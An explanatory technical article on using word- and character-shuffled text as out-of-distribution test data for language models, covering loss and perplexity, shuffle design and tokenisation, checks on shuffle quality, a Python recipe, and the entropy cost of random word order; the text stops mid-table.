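# Shuffled text as out-of-distribution test data for language models

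## What a shuffled test set is and what it tests

A shuffled test set is text from outside a language model's training data whose characters or words have been deliberately reordered. Shuffling keeps the same letters or words but removes some of the text's structure, such as spelling, grammar or the order of events in a story. Researchers use these sets to find out how much a model's performance depends on that structure. The sets are also an easy way to get out-of-distribution (OOD) text, meaning text drawn from a different distribution than the training data, though calling shuffled text OOD needs some justification.

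### Predicting the next token

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a passage, given the text so far. In the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a real text, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the token that actually follows more probable (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026).

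The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. Loss is the average penalty over a text of $N$ tokens, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

Lower is better for both loss and perplexity. The 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin) gives a toy example of a language with only three words, red, blue and green. The test text is "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a loss of 1.10 and a perplexity of exactly 3, because it has three equally likely options at every step. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each has a loss of 0.64 and a perplexity of 1.89, because the next word is usually red.

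Word order doesn't affect the perplexity of either of these toy models, because neither uses the preceding words. Changing the test text to "red blue red red red" leaves both perplexities the same. Real language models do use the preceding words, which lowers their perplexity considerably. Jurafsky and Martin compare three simple models of *Wall Street Journal* text. Perplexity is 962 for the model that uses only word frequencies, 170 for the one that also uses the previous word, and 109 for the one that uses the previous two words. A thorough word shuffle removes most of the word-order information that produced that drop.

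### Held-out text and unfamiliar text

Testers normally measure loss on held-out text, which they keep out of the training data so that they don't score the model on passages it has already trained on. Held-out text usually comes from the same collection as the training text, so a good score shows that the model can handle new examples of a familiar kind, but is little evidence that it can handle other kinds.

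In *When to Ponder*, Sim (2026) measured this gap with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, after training an added layer on Python code. The smallest version had a loss of 2.324 on held-out Python (a perplexity of about 10.2) and 6.13 on Go, a programming language missing from that extra training (a perplexity of about 460). The largest version did better on Python (1.875) but worse on Go (6.52). These are single runs on old models, but newer models also do worse on slightly altered input. When Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, put one-character typos into 5% of the words in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.26% to 86.45%.

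The general name for a mismatch between training data and test data is distribution shift. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) defines it with inputs $x$ and correct outputs $y$, whose joint distribution splits into two factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

In covariate shift, only $p(x)$ changes, so the inputs look different but the right answer for any given input stays the same. In label shift, only $p(y \mid x)$ changes, so the right answers to familiar inputs change. In full shift, both change. Shuffled text can involve more than one of these shifts. A film review with its words in random order, still marked "positive", is a case of covariate shift, provided the label still fits. Predicting the next token of shuffled text involves full shift, because both the inputs and the correct continuations have changed.

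All this assumes that someone knows the training distribution, but for large models hardly anyone does. *AP-OOD* (2026) lists three obstacles: companies keep their training data private, the data are so broad that it is hard to find anything outside them, and training in several phases makes it unclear which distribution should count as the reference. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) likewise calls the distribution's boundary blurry for models trained on web-scale text. Researchers often take the shift for granted, which *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* calls "assumed shift".

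Much work with shuffled text probably belongs under that label. A particular random ordering of a long sentence has almost certainly never appeared online, but other scrambled text certainly has, in word puzzles, garbled scans and the popular meme about reading words with jumbled letters. So shuffling can easily produce sequences a model hasn't seen, but that doesn't guarantee that their distribution is new to the model.

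Two studies partly get around this. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, use a model's own perplexity on a statement as a proxy for how far out of distribution the statement is. They checked this on OLMo, a model family with public training data, and found that perplexity tracked how often a statement's short word sequences occur in the corpus. The proxy is reasonable for their purpose, but it can't explain why a model has a high loss on shuffled text, because perplexity is calculated from the loss. Suresh and colleagues instead trained a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of simple machine-written stories that should contain no typos, so any typo is new to the model. This approach is much cleaner, but the model has only 25 million parameters, and we can't assume that the result carries over to a model trained on the web.

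Even a test set that is clearly out of distribution covers only one kind of unfamiliar data. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. OPT 30B, a Meta model from 2022, scored 96.1% on the dataset it was trained on and 86.0% on one of the others. On PAWS, where paired sentences share most of their words but may differ in meaning, it scored 49.7%, about the 50% expected from guessing. Models that did well on one unfamiliar dataset did not reliably do well on another. A score on shuffled text is therefore evidence of how well a model handles shuffled text, and it takes further argument to treat that score as evidence of general robustness.

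### The cat on the mat

Take the sentence "the cat sat on the mat". A word shuffle might turn it into:

> cat the on mat sat the

The words and their counts are intact (this is what the term "bag of words" refers to), but no word comes right after the word it used to follow. A character shuffle within each word might give:

> hte tac ast no eth tma

Shuffling the letters within each word keeps the words in their original order but scrambles their spelling. A popular milder version, the inner-letter shuffle, keeps each word's first and last letters fixed, so words of three letters or fewer don't change.

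A character shuffle also changes the tokens. "The" is normally a single token, while "hte" often splits into several. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity is very sensitive to how a system divides text into tokens. This matters here because perplexities from before and after a character shuffle are averages over different tokens.

### Three uses of the same text

Papers that "test a model on shuffled text" may be doing any of three quite different things.

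| Use | What the model receives | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the shuffled text | "cat the on mat sat the" | The probability of each token as it comes |
| Accuracy on a task | The same words, plus a question about them | Whether the answer is right |
| Restoration | "hte tac ast no eth tma", plus a request for the original | How close the output is to the original |

A low loss on shuffled text means that the model still predicts well without the usual word order. Random ordering makes the next word partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor of the shuffled source would have some loss. This irreducible loss is the floor, and a fair test compares the model's loss with it rather than with the loss on the original text. A model close to the floor has adjusted to the fact that neighbouring words no longer carry their usual information, and relies on what is left,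 such as which words are common and which suit the topic. An average loss clearly below the supposed floor, over a large test set, is a reason to suspect that the shuffle left more order in place than intended or that the floor was wrong.

*Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) shuffles a document and uses perplexity to guess whether a person or a machine wrote it. The score is used to classify the document rather than to evaluate the model, so neither a high nor a low value counts as success for the model.

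The meaning of high accuracy on a shuffled task depends on whether the task needs the structure that the shuffle removed. If the input is "cat the on mat sat the" and the question is which animal the text mentions, the answer is "cat" in any order, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model uses word order. If the question is what sat on what, the shuffled words fit "the mat sat on the cat" equally well, and a model that answers correctly is probably relying on the knowledge that cats sit on mats and not the reverse. If the shuffle instead scrambles the letters within each word, as in "hte tac ast no eth tma", both questions remain answerable, and a correct answer suggests that the model coped with the damaged spelling.

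For some tasks, high accuracy on shuffled text is a bad sign. In *ShufText*, Taware, Varat and colleagues (2021) took sentences that a classifier had labelled correctly, shuffled the words, kept the old labels and counted how often the classifier's answer stayed the same. A banking chatbot that files "bank balance my what is" under balance enquiries is correct by the usual measure, but Taware and colleagues read a high count of such answers as a sign that the classifier relies too much on keywords and ignores sentence structure.

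High confidence on shuffled text does not necessarily reveal a weakness in the classifier. A human clerk would file the scrambled request under the same label as the original. Taware and colleagues concede that this label is the closest available, but they object to the classifier's high confidence in it. If keywords are enough to settle the answer, a high score may show only that the task is easy. It is evidence of a weakness when the new word order changes the correct answer but the model's answer stays the same.

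The scoring method can also mislead. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) describes an exploratory test in which the older GPT-3.5-turbo summarised program code with all its tokens shuffled. The metric rewarded word overlap with a reference summary, so overlap alone could account for part of the score on shuffled code.

*Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can understand a passage whose letters have been scrambled. The researchers asked questions about the scrambled passage and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy when given the clean passage and when given a version with letters replaced at random. The random-letter score shows how well the model does by guessing or from prior knowledge, and without it the scrambled score would be hard to interpret. If a model scores 90% with the clean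 passage, 40% with random letters and 80% with the scrambled passage, it has kept 40 of the 50 points it gained from the clean passage, or 80%.

In a restoration test, the tester asks the model for the original text. Cao and colleagues score the output by edit distance, the number of single-character changes that separate two strings, and report what share of the distance created by scrambling the model removed. A good score means that the model can work out the original from what survived. To restore "tac", it needs context, because "cat" and "act" are both possible. When whole words are shuffled, the original may not be recoverable. If it was "the cat sat on the mat", a model that answered "on the mat the cat sat" would lose points, even though the answer is good English and uses the same six words.

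A bad score is ambiguous too, since the model may have misunderstood an odd request. Cao and colleagues added their question-answering test for this reason. It also matters whether the model works from instructions alone, as in their tests, or is first trained on the task, as in *Language Re-generation* (2026), where the models learned to rebuild shuffled passages. A test can also target meaning instead of exact wording. *Word Form Matters* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a model reconstructs the meaning of a scrambled word.

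### Memorised content, contamination and templates

Memorised content is text or answers that a model can reproduce because it saw them in training. The strictest test, which *FictionalQA* (2025) uses, gives the model the first part of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest word for word. However, models often learn a fact without memorising any passage that contains it. According to *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), a word-for-word match also doesn't show that the model memorised the text unless the model does worse on comparable text from outside the training data.

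Contamination means that the training data contains test items or near copies of them. It inflates scores and is hard for outsiders to rule out. Boglioni and colleagues tried two detection methods on their models and got inconclusive results in most cases.

To make a templated stress test, researchers write sentence patterns that each target one ability or weakness, then fill in the slots with different words. The template "The ANIMAL sat on the OBJECT. What is under the ANIMAL?" produces hundreds of items with known answers, and its author decides exactly what varies between them. A shuffled set gives researchers much less control over what varies, but it keeps the vocabulary and variety of text that people actually wrote.

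## How to build a shuffled test set

Shuffling text takes a few lines of code, and most of the work is in deciding how to do it. The builder picks held-out text, then chooses what to move (the shuffle unit), how far it may move (the shuffle scope), and how to handle spaces, punctuation and capitals. Each item is then shuffled using a recorded seed, the number that starts a random-number generator and makes its output repeatable. The builder runs the shuffled text through the model's tokeniser and checks what the shuffle changed. The set also includes the unshuffled copy of each item for comparison.

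### Text, unit and scope

The text should be private or newer than the model's training data. Cao and colleagues used items from 17 March to 4 August 2023 from RealtimeQA, a weekly series of quiz questions about the news. Models from 2026 have probably trained on that news, so a new test should use private or more recent text. For their question-answering test, Cao and colleagues also removed 73 of the 419 items by hand because the supporting sentence didn't contain enough information to answer the question. If an item can't be answered from the clean text, it can't be used to measure the damage from shuffling.

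Shuffling only part of the model's input is usually best. Cao and colleagues scrambled the news passage and left the question intact, so a wrong answer was unlikely to come from a misread question.

The builder can shuffle characters, tokens, words, blocks of words or sentences, within a scope that ranges from a single word to a whole corpus. When shuffling characters, the builder also chooses how many words to scramble and which letters may move. Cao and colleagues scrambled 20%, 50% or 100% of the words. In different versions, they let every letter move, kept the first letter in place, or kept both the first and last in place. They left numerals alone, which is sensible because scrambling 1945 into 4519 produces a different number rather than a misspelling.

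The inner-letter shuffle leaves many words unchanged. It can't alter words of fewer than four letters, and Sperduti and Moreo (2025) report in *Typoglycemia under the Hood* that these make up about 44% of the British National Corpus, a collection of roughly 100 million words of English. A four-letter word has only two inner letters, so a random shuffle leaves it unchanged half the time, or always if the two letters are the same, as in "been".

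Some scrambles also produce a different real word, such as "form" for "from". Sperduti and Moreo found 1,372 words in the corpus that share their first, last and inner letters with another word. These words are only 0.12% of the vocabulary, but they occur 1,828 times each on average and make up about one word in forty of running text. If every letter can move, the count rises to 13,904 words, which by the same calculation cover roughly a third of the text because they include common words like "who" and "how". Context usually makes clear which word the writer meant. BERT, a Google model from 2018, chose correctly about 97% of the time, but it saw the rest of the sentence unscrambled.

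### Spaces, punctuation and capitals

If the code splits "The cat sat on the mat." at the spaces, the first unit is "The" with its capital and the last is "mat." with its full stop. After shuffling, the capital and full stop still show which words began and ended the sentence. O'Connor and Andreas (2021) shuffled words this way in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, and their scrambled news sentence has "old," and "Vinken," in odd places with the commas still attached.

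Separating punctuation from words before shuffling causes a different problem, because it can also split contractions. In an example from *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021), "weren't" is split into "were" and "n't", and shuffling puts the two parts four places apart. This separates the negation from its verb, which matters if the task depends on negation.

*Luminol-AIDetect* describes a compromise that keeps paragraphs in their original order. If a paragraph has only one sentence, the procedure shuffles its words and leaves the final punctuation mark in place. Otherwise, it shuffles whole sentences. A test set built this way would mix severe damage to short texts with mild damage to long ones.

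Another option is to remove the clues by deleting punctuation and lowercasing everything. *SenTest* (Chavan, Patankar and colleagues, 2023) did this as part of its shuffle, then compared accuracy with that on the original test set. The two sets therefore differed in punctuation and case as well as word order, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from word order. Applying the same cleaning to the unshuffled copy fixes this.

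### The sentence randomiser, line by line

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) give the best-documented word shuffle, as twenty lines of pseudo-code, in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*. They used it to prepare training data, but it works equally well for test data.

The procedure takes a sentence, a seed and a block length *n* (line 1). It splits the sentence into a list of words (line 2) and initializes the random-number generator with the seed (line 3). For an ordinary word shuffle, *n* is 1 and the procedure skips from line 4 to line 15.

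If *n* is larger, lines 5 to 14 first join neighbouring words into blocks. Lines 6 and 7 list every place where a block of *n* words could start without overlapping an existing block. If there is more than one such place (line 8), line 9 picks one at random, lines 10 to 12 replace its *n* words with a single unit, and the loop repeats. Otherwise, lines 13 and 14 end the loop, so if exactly one more block would fit, those words stay loose. For example, a six-word sentence with *n* = 4 becomes three units: one block and two loose words.

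Lines 15 to 18 do the shuffling. Line 16 puts the units in random order. Line 17 counts the positions that hold the same unit as before, and line 18 accepts the order only if that count is zero. Otherwise, the procedure returns to line 16 and shuffles again. Lines 19 and 20 join the units into a sentence and return it.

If the first draw for "the cat sat on the mat" is "the mat on cat the sat", line 17 counts two matches, because "the" is still in first and fifth place, and line 18 rejects the order. If the next draw is "cat the on mat sat the", there are no matches and the procedure returns it.

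Anyone who copies the code should add a limit on the number of attempts, because it can run forever. A one-word sentence can never pass line 18, and neither can "no no yes", where one word fills more than half the positions.

Sinha and colleagues shuffled every sentence with the same random seed, so sentences of the same length generally got the same new order, which a model could in principle learn to undo. They rebuilt the data with varied seeds and found little difference on most tasks. Giving each test item its own seed avoids this problem.

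### Why the rule takes about 2.7 draws

The rule that no word may keep its place came from *UnNatural Language Inference*. Mathematicians call an order that satisfies it a derangement. If a sentence has *n* different words, each has a 1/*n* chance of landing in its old place, so on average exactly one word stays put, however long the sentence is. To find the chance that none does, start from 1, subtract the chances for single words, add back the pairs that this subtracts twice, and carry on alternating:

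$$P(\text{no word in place}) = 1 - 1 + \frac{1}{2!} - \frac{1}{3!} + \dots \pm \frac{1}{n!} \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.368$$

The sum settles very quickly. With six different words, 265 of the 720 possible orders pass, which is already 0.368. If each draw succeeds with probability 1/*e*, the average number of draws is *e*, or about 2.7. (Sinha and colleagues give the number of permitted orders as $(N-1)!$, which would be 120 for six words. That formula is wrong, but the code doesn't use it.)

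Repeated words make the rule harder to satisfy because line 17 compares the words themselves rather than their original positions. In "the cat sat on the mat", neither "the" may land in first or fifth place. Only 168 of the 720 orders pass, and the average rises to 4.3 draws.

If every word must change position, the shuffle is no longer uniform. The permitted orders are equally likely, but the others never occur. The shuffled text therefore keeps some information about the original order. For example, if a sentence began with a capitalised "The", the shuffled version never does. A two-word sentence always comes out swapped, so anyone can restore it.

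The rule also does nothing to separate neighbouring words. "Mat the cat sat on the" has no word in its original place, yet it keeps four of the five original adjacent pairs. In very short sentences, the rule can even keep more pairs than a uniform shuffle does. It allows only two orders of three different words, and both keep one of the two original pairs, while a uniform shuffle keeps two thirds of a pair on average.

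A uniform shuffle is a better default than one that forces every word to move, especially for measuring loss, because the irreducible loss is easier to work out when every order is equally likely. Forcing every word to move makes sense when the test is specifically about words being in the wrong position.

### Before or after tokenisation

GPT-2's tokeniser splits "bookshelf" into three tokens, "books", "he" and "lf", in an example from *Mission* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024). If the builder shuffles words before tokenising, those three tokens stay together in the right order. The test text then still contains some correct token sequences, although it is supposed to have none.

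Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, pointed out that Sinha and colleagues' data had this property. They trained small models on both kinds of text, and the models trained on text shuffled before tokenisation learned more about word order.

Kallini and colleagues shuffled the tokens in each sentence. Their sentence "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." can become "messy books his he very . lf He cleans", with the pieces of "bookshelf" scattered and the full stop in the middle.

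Even this leaves some information about position, because short and long sentences use different words. "Thank", for example, is common in short phrases such as "thank you". A short sentence has no fifteenth position, so every token there comes from a longer sentence, and its position is still weak evidence of which token it is. Ravishankar and colleagues tested this explanation by training small models on sentences of randomly drawn tokens. The models showed signs of having learned about position when short and long sentences drew from different pools of tokens, but not when all sentences drew from the same pool.

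Pooling tokens across the corpus removes this trace, but it also mixes topics from different documents, which is a much bigger change than most tests need.

For most test sets, shuffling words before tokenising is more practical than shuffling tokens, because the result is readable and every model gets the same text. A token shuffle suits questions about token order in one model, since another model's tokeniser would split the text differently. The builder should pass the shuffled token IDs directly to the model, because if they are converted back to text, the tokeniser may join neighbouring pieces into new tokens.

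### More tokens for the same letters

Here is what a character shuffle does to a short phrase under GPT-2's tokeniser, which attaches the space before a word to the word's first token:

| Version | Text | Tokens | Token count | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | on the mat | on / the / mat | 3 | 10 |
| Scrambled | no hte tma | no / h / te / t / ma | 5 | 10 |

Each plain English letter or space takes one byte of computer storage. Both versions have ten bytes, but the scrambled one has two more tokens. "No" is still one token because it happens to be a word. The other two words break into fragments that rarely follow one another in ordinary text.

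The extra tokens change the average loss. With $T$ tokens and $B$ bytes,

$$\text{loss per byte} = \frac{T}{B} \times \text{loss per token}$$

Suppose a model's total loss is 12 nats on the original phrase, which has 3 tokens, and 17.5 nats on the scrambled one, which has 5 (these numbers are invented). Loss per token falls from 4.0 to 3.5 and perplexity falls from 55 to 33, so the scrambled phrase seems easier to predict. Both phrases are 10 bytes long, so loss per byte rises from 1.2 to 1.75. Loss per byte is the right comparison, because the model gave the scrambled phrase a probability about 245 times lower.

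For character shuffles, total loss or loss per byte is therefore a better measure than loss per token. The choice matters little for word shuffles, because they barely change the token count.

If a model does badly on scrambled letters, the cause could be the lost letter order or the unusual tokens that scrambling produces. To separate the two, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, gave models intact maths problems but made every character a separate token. Accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, but from 58.9% to 24.0% for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Unusual tokens alone can therefore greatly reduce a small model's accuracy, so a character-shuffled test should include this control if the builder can set the tokens directly.

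### Grading the damage with blocks and windows

To see how performance changes with the amount of disorder, the builder can use partial shuffles as well as a full one. A block shuffle cuts the text into blocks and reorders them, but keeps the order inside each block. A window shuffle cuts the text into windows, keeps them in order, and shuffles the words inside each one.

| Shuffle | Possible result | Original pairs kept, of 5 |
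|---|---|---|
| Blocks of three words | on the mat the cat sat | 4 |
| Blocks of two words | the mat sat on the cat | 4 |
| Windows of three words | sat the cat the mat on | 2 |
| Whole sentence | cat the on mat sat the | 0 |

Shuffling blocks of words can move a word a long way but keeps most neighbours together. In a long text, shuffling blocks of three words preserves at least two thirds of the original adjacent pairs. Shuffling words within windows of three preserves only about a quarter of the pairs, but moves no word more than two places. A shuffle becomes milder with larger blocks and more severe with larger windows.

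A shuffle that breaks only a few adjacent word pairs can still change a sentence's meaning. "The mat sat on the cat" is grammatical and keeps four of the five pairs in "The cat sat on the mat," but it means something different.

*Local Structure Matters Most* (Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) controls block size with a single number, ρ. The code goes through the text and ends the current block after each unit with probability ρ. A ρ of 0.25 gives blocks of about four units, and a ρ of 1 gives a full shuffle. The paper also uses a neighbour flip, which swaps a unit with the one to its right with probability ρ. This disturbs local order but moves most units very little.

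Whole sentences can also be shuffled, either singly or in blocks. *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (2021) tested whether models could tell original documents from shuffled ones. Accuracy fell from 94.5% with single sentences to 77.9% with blocks of five, because larger blocks leave fewer breaks in the original order. Those models are old, but the paper's advice to test several block sizes still holds.

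More recent work supports using window size as a scale of severity, with some exceptions. In *Anything Goes?* (2025), which trained models on shuffled text in several languages, smaller windows consistently gave lower perplexity. In *Language Re-generation*, where models learned to restore shuffled sentences, perplexity was also much lower for shuffles within windows than for full shuffles. But the best rate of exact restoration was higher for full shuffles, at about 23% compared with 17%. Since the ranking of shuffles can depend on the measure, the builder should describe severity by how the shuffle changed the text, not by how a model scored.

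### Checking the result

A check of the shuffled set should start with a count of the adjacent word pairs that survived. In a uniform shuffle of *n* different words, each of the *n* − 1 original pairs has a 1/*n* chance of ending up together again in the same order. On average, just under one pair survives per sentence, whatever its length. That is 20% of the pairs in a five-word sentence and 4% in a 25-word sentence. A much higher count points to a bug or many repeated phrases. Longer surviving runs need a separate count because they matter for memorised content.

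Another problem with short sentences is that they have few possible orders. *UnNatural Language Inference* used 100 orders per item and dropped sentences of fewer than six words. This cut-off makes sense because, under the rule that no word may stay in its original place, five different words have only 44 orders, while six have 265. Repeated words can still leave a six-word sentence with fewer than 100. "The cat sat on the mat" has only 84 distinct orders under the rule.

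Many papers report BLEU, an overlap score from machine translation, but the percentage of adjacent word pairs that survive the shuffle is easier to interpret. BLEU-2 normally combines matches of single words with matches of pairs, and shuffling preserves all the single words. The BLEU-2 of 0.49 that Sinha and colleagues report for their full word shuffle therefore corresponds to roughly a quarter of the pairs surviving, rather than half. That is still more than a random shuffle should leave in sentences of ordinary length, so details of the scoring may have raised the score.

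Clouâtre and colleagues offer two measures that work whatever unit is shuffled. chrF-2 scores how many pairs of neighbouring characters remain, on a scale from 0 to 1. The index displacement count is the average distance that characters move, as a share of the text's length. It is 0 for unchanged text, about 0.33 for a full character shuffle, and 0.5 for text written backwards.

A shuffle can move characters far but barely lower chrF-2, or do the reverse. When Clouâtre and colleagues shuffled the words of "The scholar is typesetting.", characters moved 29% of the text's length on average, but chrF-2 was still 0.92. When they flipped neighbouring characters instead, producing "heT cshlori sa typeesttnig.", characters moved only 4% of the length, but chrF-2 fell to 0.32. Reporting both measures shows whether a shuffle broke up the words or only moved them around.

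Token counts are also a quick check. Clouâtre and colleagues divide the number of characters by the number of tokens. A word shuffle should leave this ratio almost unchanged, so a clear drop suggests that the code damaged the spaces or the spelling. A character shuffle should lower the ratio, and the results should include the size of the drop.

One random order can be unusually easy or hard, so the builder should repeat the shuffle with several seeds and report the average and the spread. Reporting only the best result is misleading, because the more orders a tester tries, the more likely the model is to answer correctly on one of them by luck.

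### A recipe

This Python function shuffles the words of one sentence. The optional setting `no_fixed` requires every word to change position, and the function returns nothing if it can't find a permitted order.

```python
import random

def shuffle_words(sentence, seed, no_fixed=False, max_tries=1000):
    words = sentence.split()
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    for _ in range(max_tries):
        new = words[:]
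        rng.shuffle(new)
        if not no_fixed or all(a != b for a, b in zip(new, words)):
            return " ".join(new)
    return None
```

To build a test set with it:

1. Collect text from after the model's training cut-off, and drop sentences of fewer than six words.
2. Decide on punctuation and capitals, and clean every text accordingly. Save this cleaned version as the unshuffled copy.
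3. Shuffle each sentence with its own seed, for example the text "run1-item57". Leave questions and instructions as they are.
4. Repeat with at least five runs. For graded severity, add versions with blocks or windows of two or three sizes.
5. Tokenise both copies with the tokeniser of the model under test, and record tokens and bytes.
6. Calculate the percentage of surviving word pairs, and read twenty items by eye.
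7. Score both copies. For each item, subtract the original's result from the shuffled one's, using total loss or loss per byte if any letters moved.
8. Average the differences within each run, then report the mean and the spread across runs, along with the code and the seeds.

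## What each shuffle keeps and removes, in bits

A model's loss is normally higher on shuffled text than on the original. Part of the rise is unavoidable, because no model can predict a random order. The rest occurs because the model fails to adjust to text without its usual order. Information theory gives an exact expression for the unavoidable part.

### Entropy and the floor under the loss

An outcome with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information. Heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit, and any one face of an eight-sided die carries 3. Entropy is the average of this quantity over everything a source might produce:

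$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}$$

Here each $x$ is a whole text, so the entropy is a total for the text rather than an average per token. A loss calculated with natural logarithms is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the texts come from a distribution $P$ and the model assigns them probabilities $Q$. The model's expected total loss then has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

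The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log_2(P/Q)$. It is zero if the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses the same split and identifies the entropy with the loss of the best possible predictor, which is the irreducible loss. The divergence is the model's excess loss.

A loss figure alone doesn't show how much of it is entropy and how much is excess, as *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out. Nobody knows either part exactly for ordinary text, but with shuffled text the tester can at least calculate how much randomness the shuffle added.

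### The cost of a random order

A uniform word shuffle is like writing each word on a card, putting the cards in a hat and drawing them out one at a time. Imagine a predictor that knows which cards are in the hat but not the order in which they will come out. For "cat the on mat sat the", it gives the six words these probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{6}\times\frac{2}{5}\times\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{1} = \frac{1}{360}$$

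The 2 is there because both cards marked "the" are still in the hat at the second draw. Any other arrangement of these words gives the same product. The denominators always run from 6 down to 1, the two draws of "the" always contribute a 2 and then a 1, and every other word contributes a 1. Severo (2024), in *Random Permutation Codes*, a thesis on compressing data whose order doesn't matter, proves the general result. If a text has $n$ words and the $i$-th distinct word occurs $c_i$ times, every distinct arrangement has the same probability, and the cost of predicting the order is

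$$\log_2\frac{n!}{\prod_i c_i!}\ \text{bits}$$

The fraction is the number of distinct arrangements. There are $n!$ ways to order the cards, but swapping identical cards doesn't change the text, so the formula divides by the number of ways to order the identical cards among themselves. The cat sentence has $6!/2! = 360$ distinct arrangements, or about 8.5 bits.

A source that gives every reordering of a text the same probability is called exchangeable. In the notation of Severo, Townsend and colleagues (2021), in *Compressing Multisets with Large Alphabets using Bits-Back Coding*, this means that for every permutation $\sigma$ of the positions,

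$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = P(x_{\sigma(1)},\dots,x_{\sigma(n)})$$

English is not exchangeable, since "the cat sat on the mat" is far more likely than "cat the on mat sat the". A uniform shuffle makes it exchangeable by giving each of the 360 distinct arrangements of these words the average of their original probabilities. The probability of the bag of words does not change.

Exchangeable words need not be independent. If a shuffler treats the full stop as a word, each shuffled sentence contains exactly one full stop, so once it has appeared, the probability of another is zero. An infinitely long exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had picked a set of word frequencies at random and then drawn every word independently from it. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved this, and *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) applies his theorem to language models. Treating shuffled text this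 way is a reasonable approximation for a long document but a poor one for a six-word sentence.

### How far the floor rises

The predictor with the hat had an unfair advantage, because a real model doesn't know the bag of words in advance. It has to predict which words will occur as well as their order. Let $X$ be the original text, $Y$ the shuffled text and $B$ their bag of words. Both texts determine the bag, so the entropy of each splits into the entropy of the bag and the entropy of the order given the bag:

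$$H(X) = H(B) + H(X \mid B), \qquad H(Y) = H(B) + H(Y \mid B)$$

For the shuffled text, the order given the bag costs the number of bits calculated above, averaged over texts. Subtracting one equation from the other removes $H(B)$ and leaves the rise in irreducible loss:

$$H(Y) - H(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{n!}{\prod_i c_i!}\right] - H(X \mid B)$$

The rise can't be negative, because no distribution over a given number of arrangements has more entropy than the uniform one.

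Suppose someone who knows English sees the bag of words from the cat sentence and guesses the original. They might assign a probability of 90% to "the cat sat on the mat", 9% to "on the mat the cat sat" and 1% to "the mat sat on the cat". With these invented figures, $H(X \mid B)$ is about 0.5 bits, so shuffling raises the floor by 8.0 bits, or 1.3 bits per word.

Severo and colleagues call the term $H(X \mid B)$ "order information". The shuffle destroys this much information about the original, because a uniformly shuffled text preserves only the original's bag. The shuffle also adds random bits, and the floor rises by the number of random bits added minus the number of meaningful bits removed. The loss can therefore rise a lot even when the shuffle removes little of the meaning.

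For whole books, researchers commonly replace the factorials with an approximation, the number of words times the entropy of the word frequencies. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) uses this approximation but warns that it needs checking when many words are rare. It is very inaccurate for single sentences, giving 13.5 bits instead of 8.5 for the cat sentence.

A related formula also works for books but not for sentences. Montemurro and Zanette (2015), in *Complexity and universality in the long-range order of words*, subtract a text's total entropy from the number of bits needed to specify the order of its words, and get about 3.5 bits per word across many languages. Their formula leaves out the entropy of the bag of words, which matters less per word as a text gets longer but accounts for most of the entropy in a short sentence. If the cat sentence has a total entropy of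 30 bits, the formula gives a change of −21.5 bits in the floor, although shuffling raises it.

### Shuffles that don't raise the floor

The identity depends on the order being random. Suppose the rule is instead to take the odd-numbered words first and then the even-numbered ones. The cat sentence becomes "the sat the cat on mat", which looks about as disordered as a random shuffle. But every original gives a different result, so the entropy and the irreducible loss are unchanged.

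Kallini and colleagues used several reversible rules like this one alongside their random shuffle. One family of rules gave the same new order to all sentences with the same number of tokens. A reversible shuffle is a useful control for a loss test because any increase in a model's total loss must come from the model.

Anyone with the code and the recorded seed can undo a shuffle, but this makes no practical difference if the generator is good. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the output of a strong pseudorandom generator looks random to any observer with limited computing power who lacks the seed. Reusing one seed for every sentence is riskier, because a model can learn the repeated order, and the formula then overstates the floor.

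The rule that no word may stay in its old place leaves 84 of the 360 arrangements of the cat sentence, and specifying one of those 84 takes 6.4 bits. But a predictor needs the original order to identify the 84. Without it, encoding the shuffled order takes between 6.4 and 8.5 bits, depending on how well the predictor can infer the original.

### Counting the cat sentence

The same counting method works for letters.

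| Shuffle of "the cat sat on the mat" | Distinct arrangements | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Inner letters | 1 | 0 |
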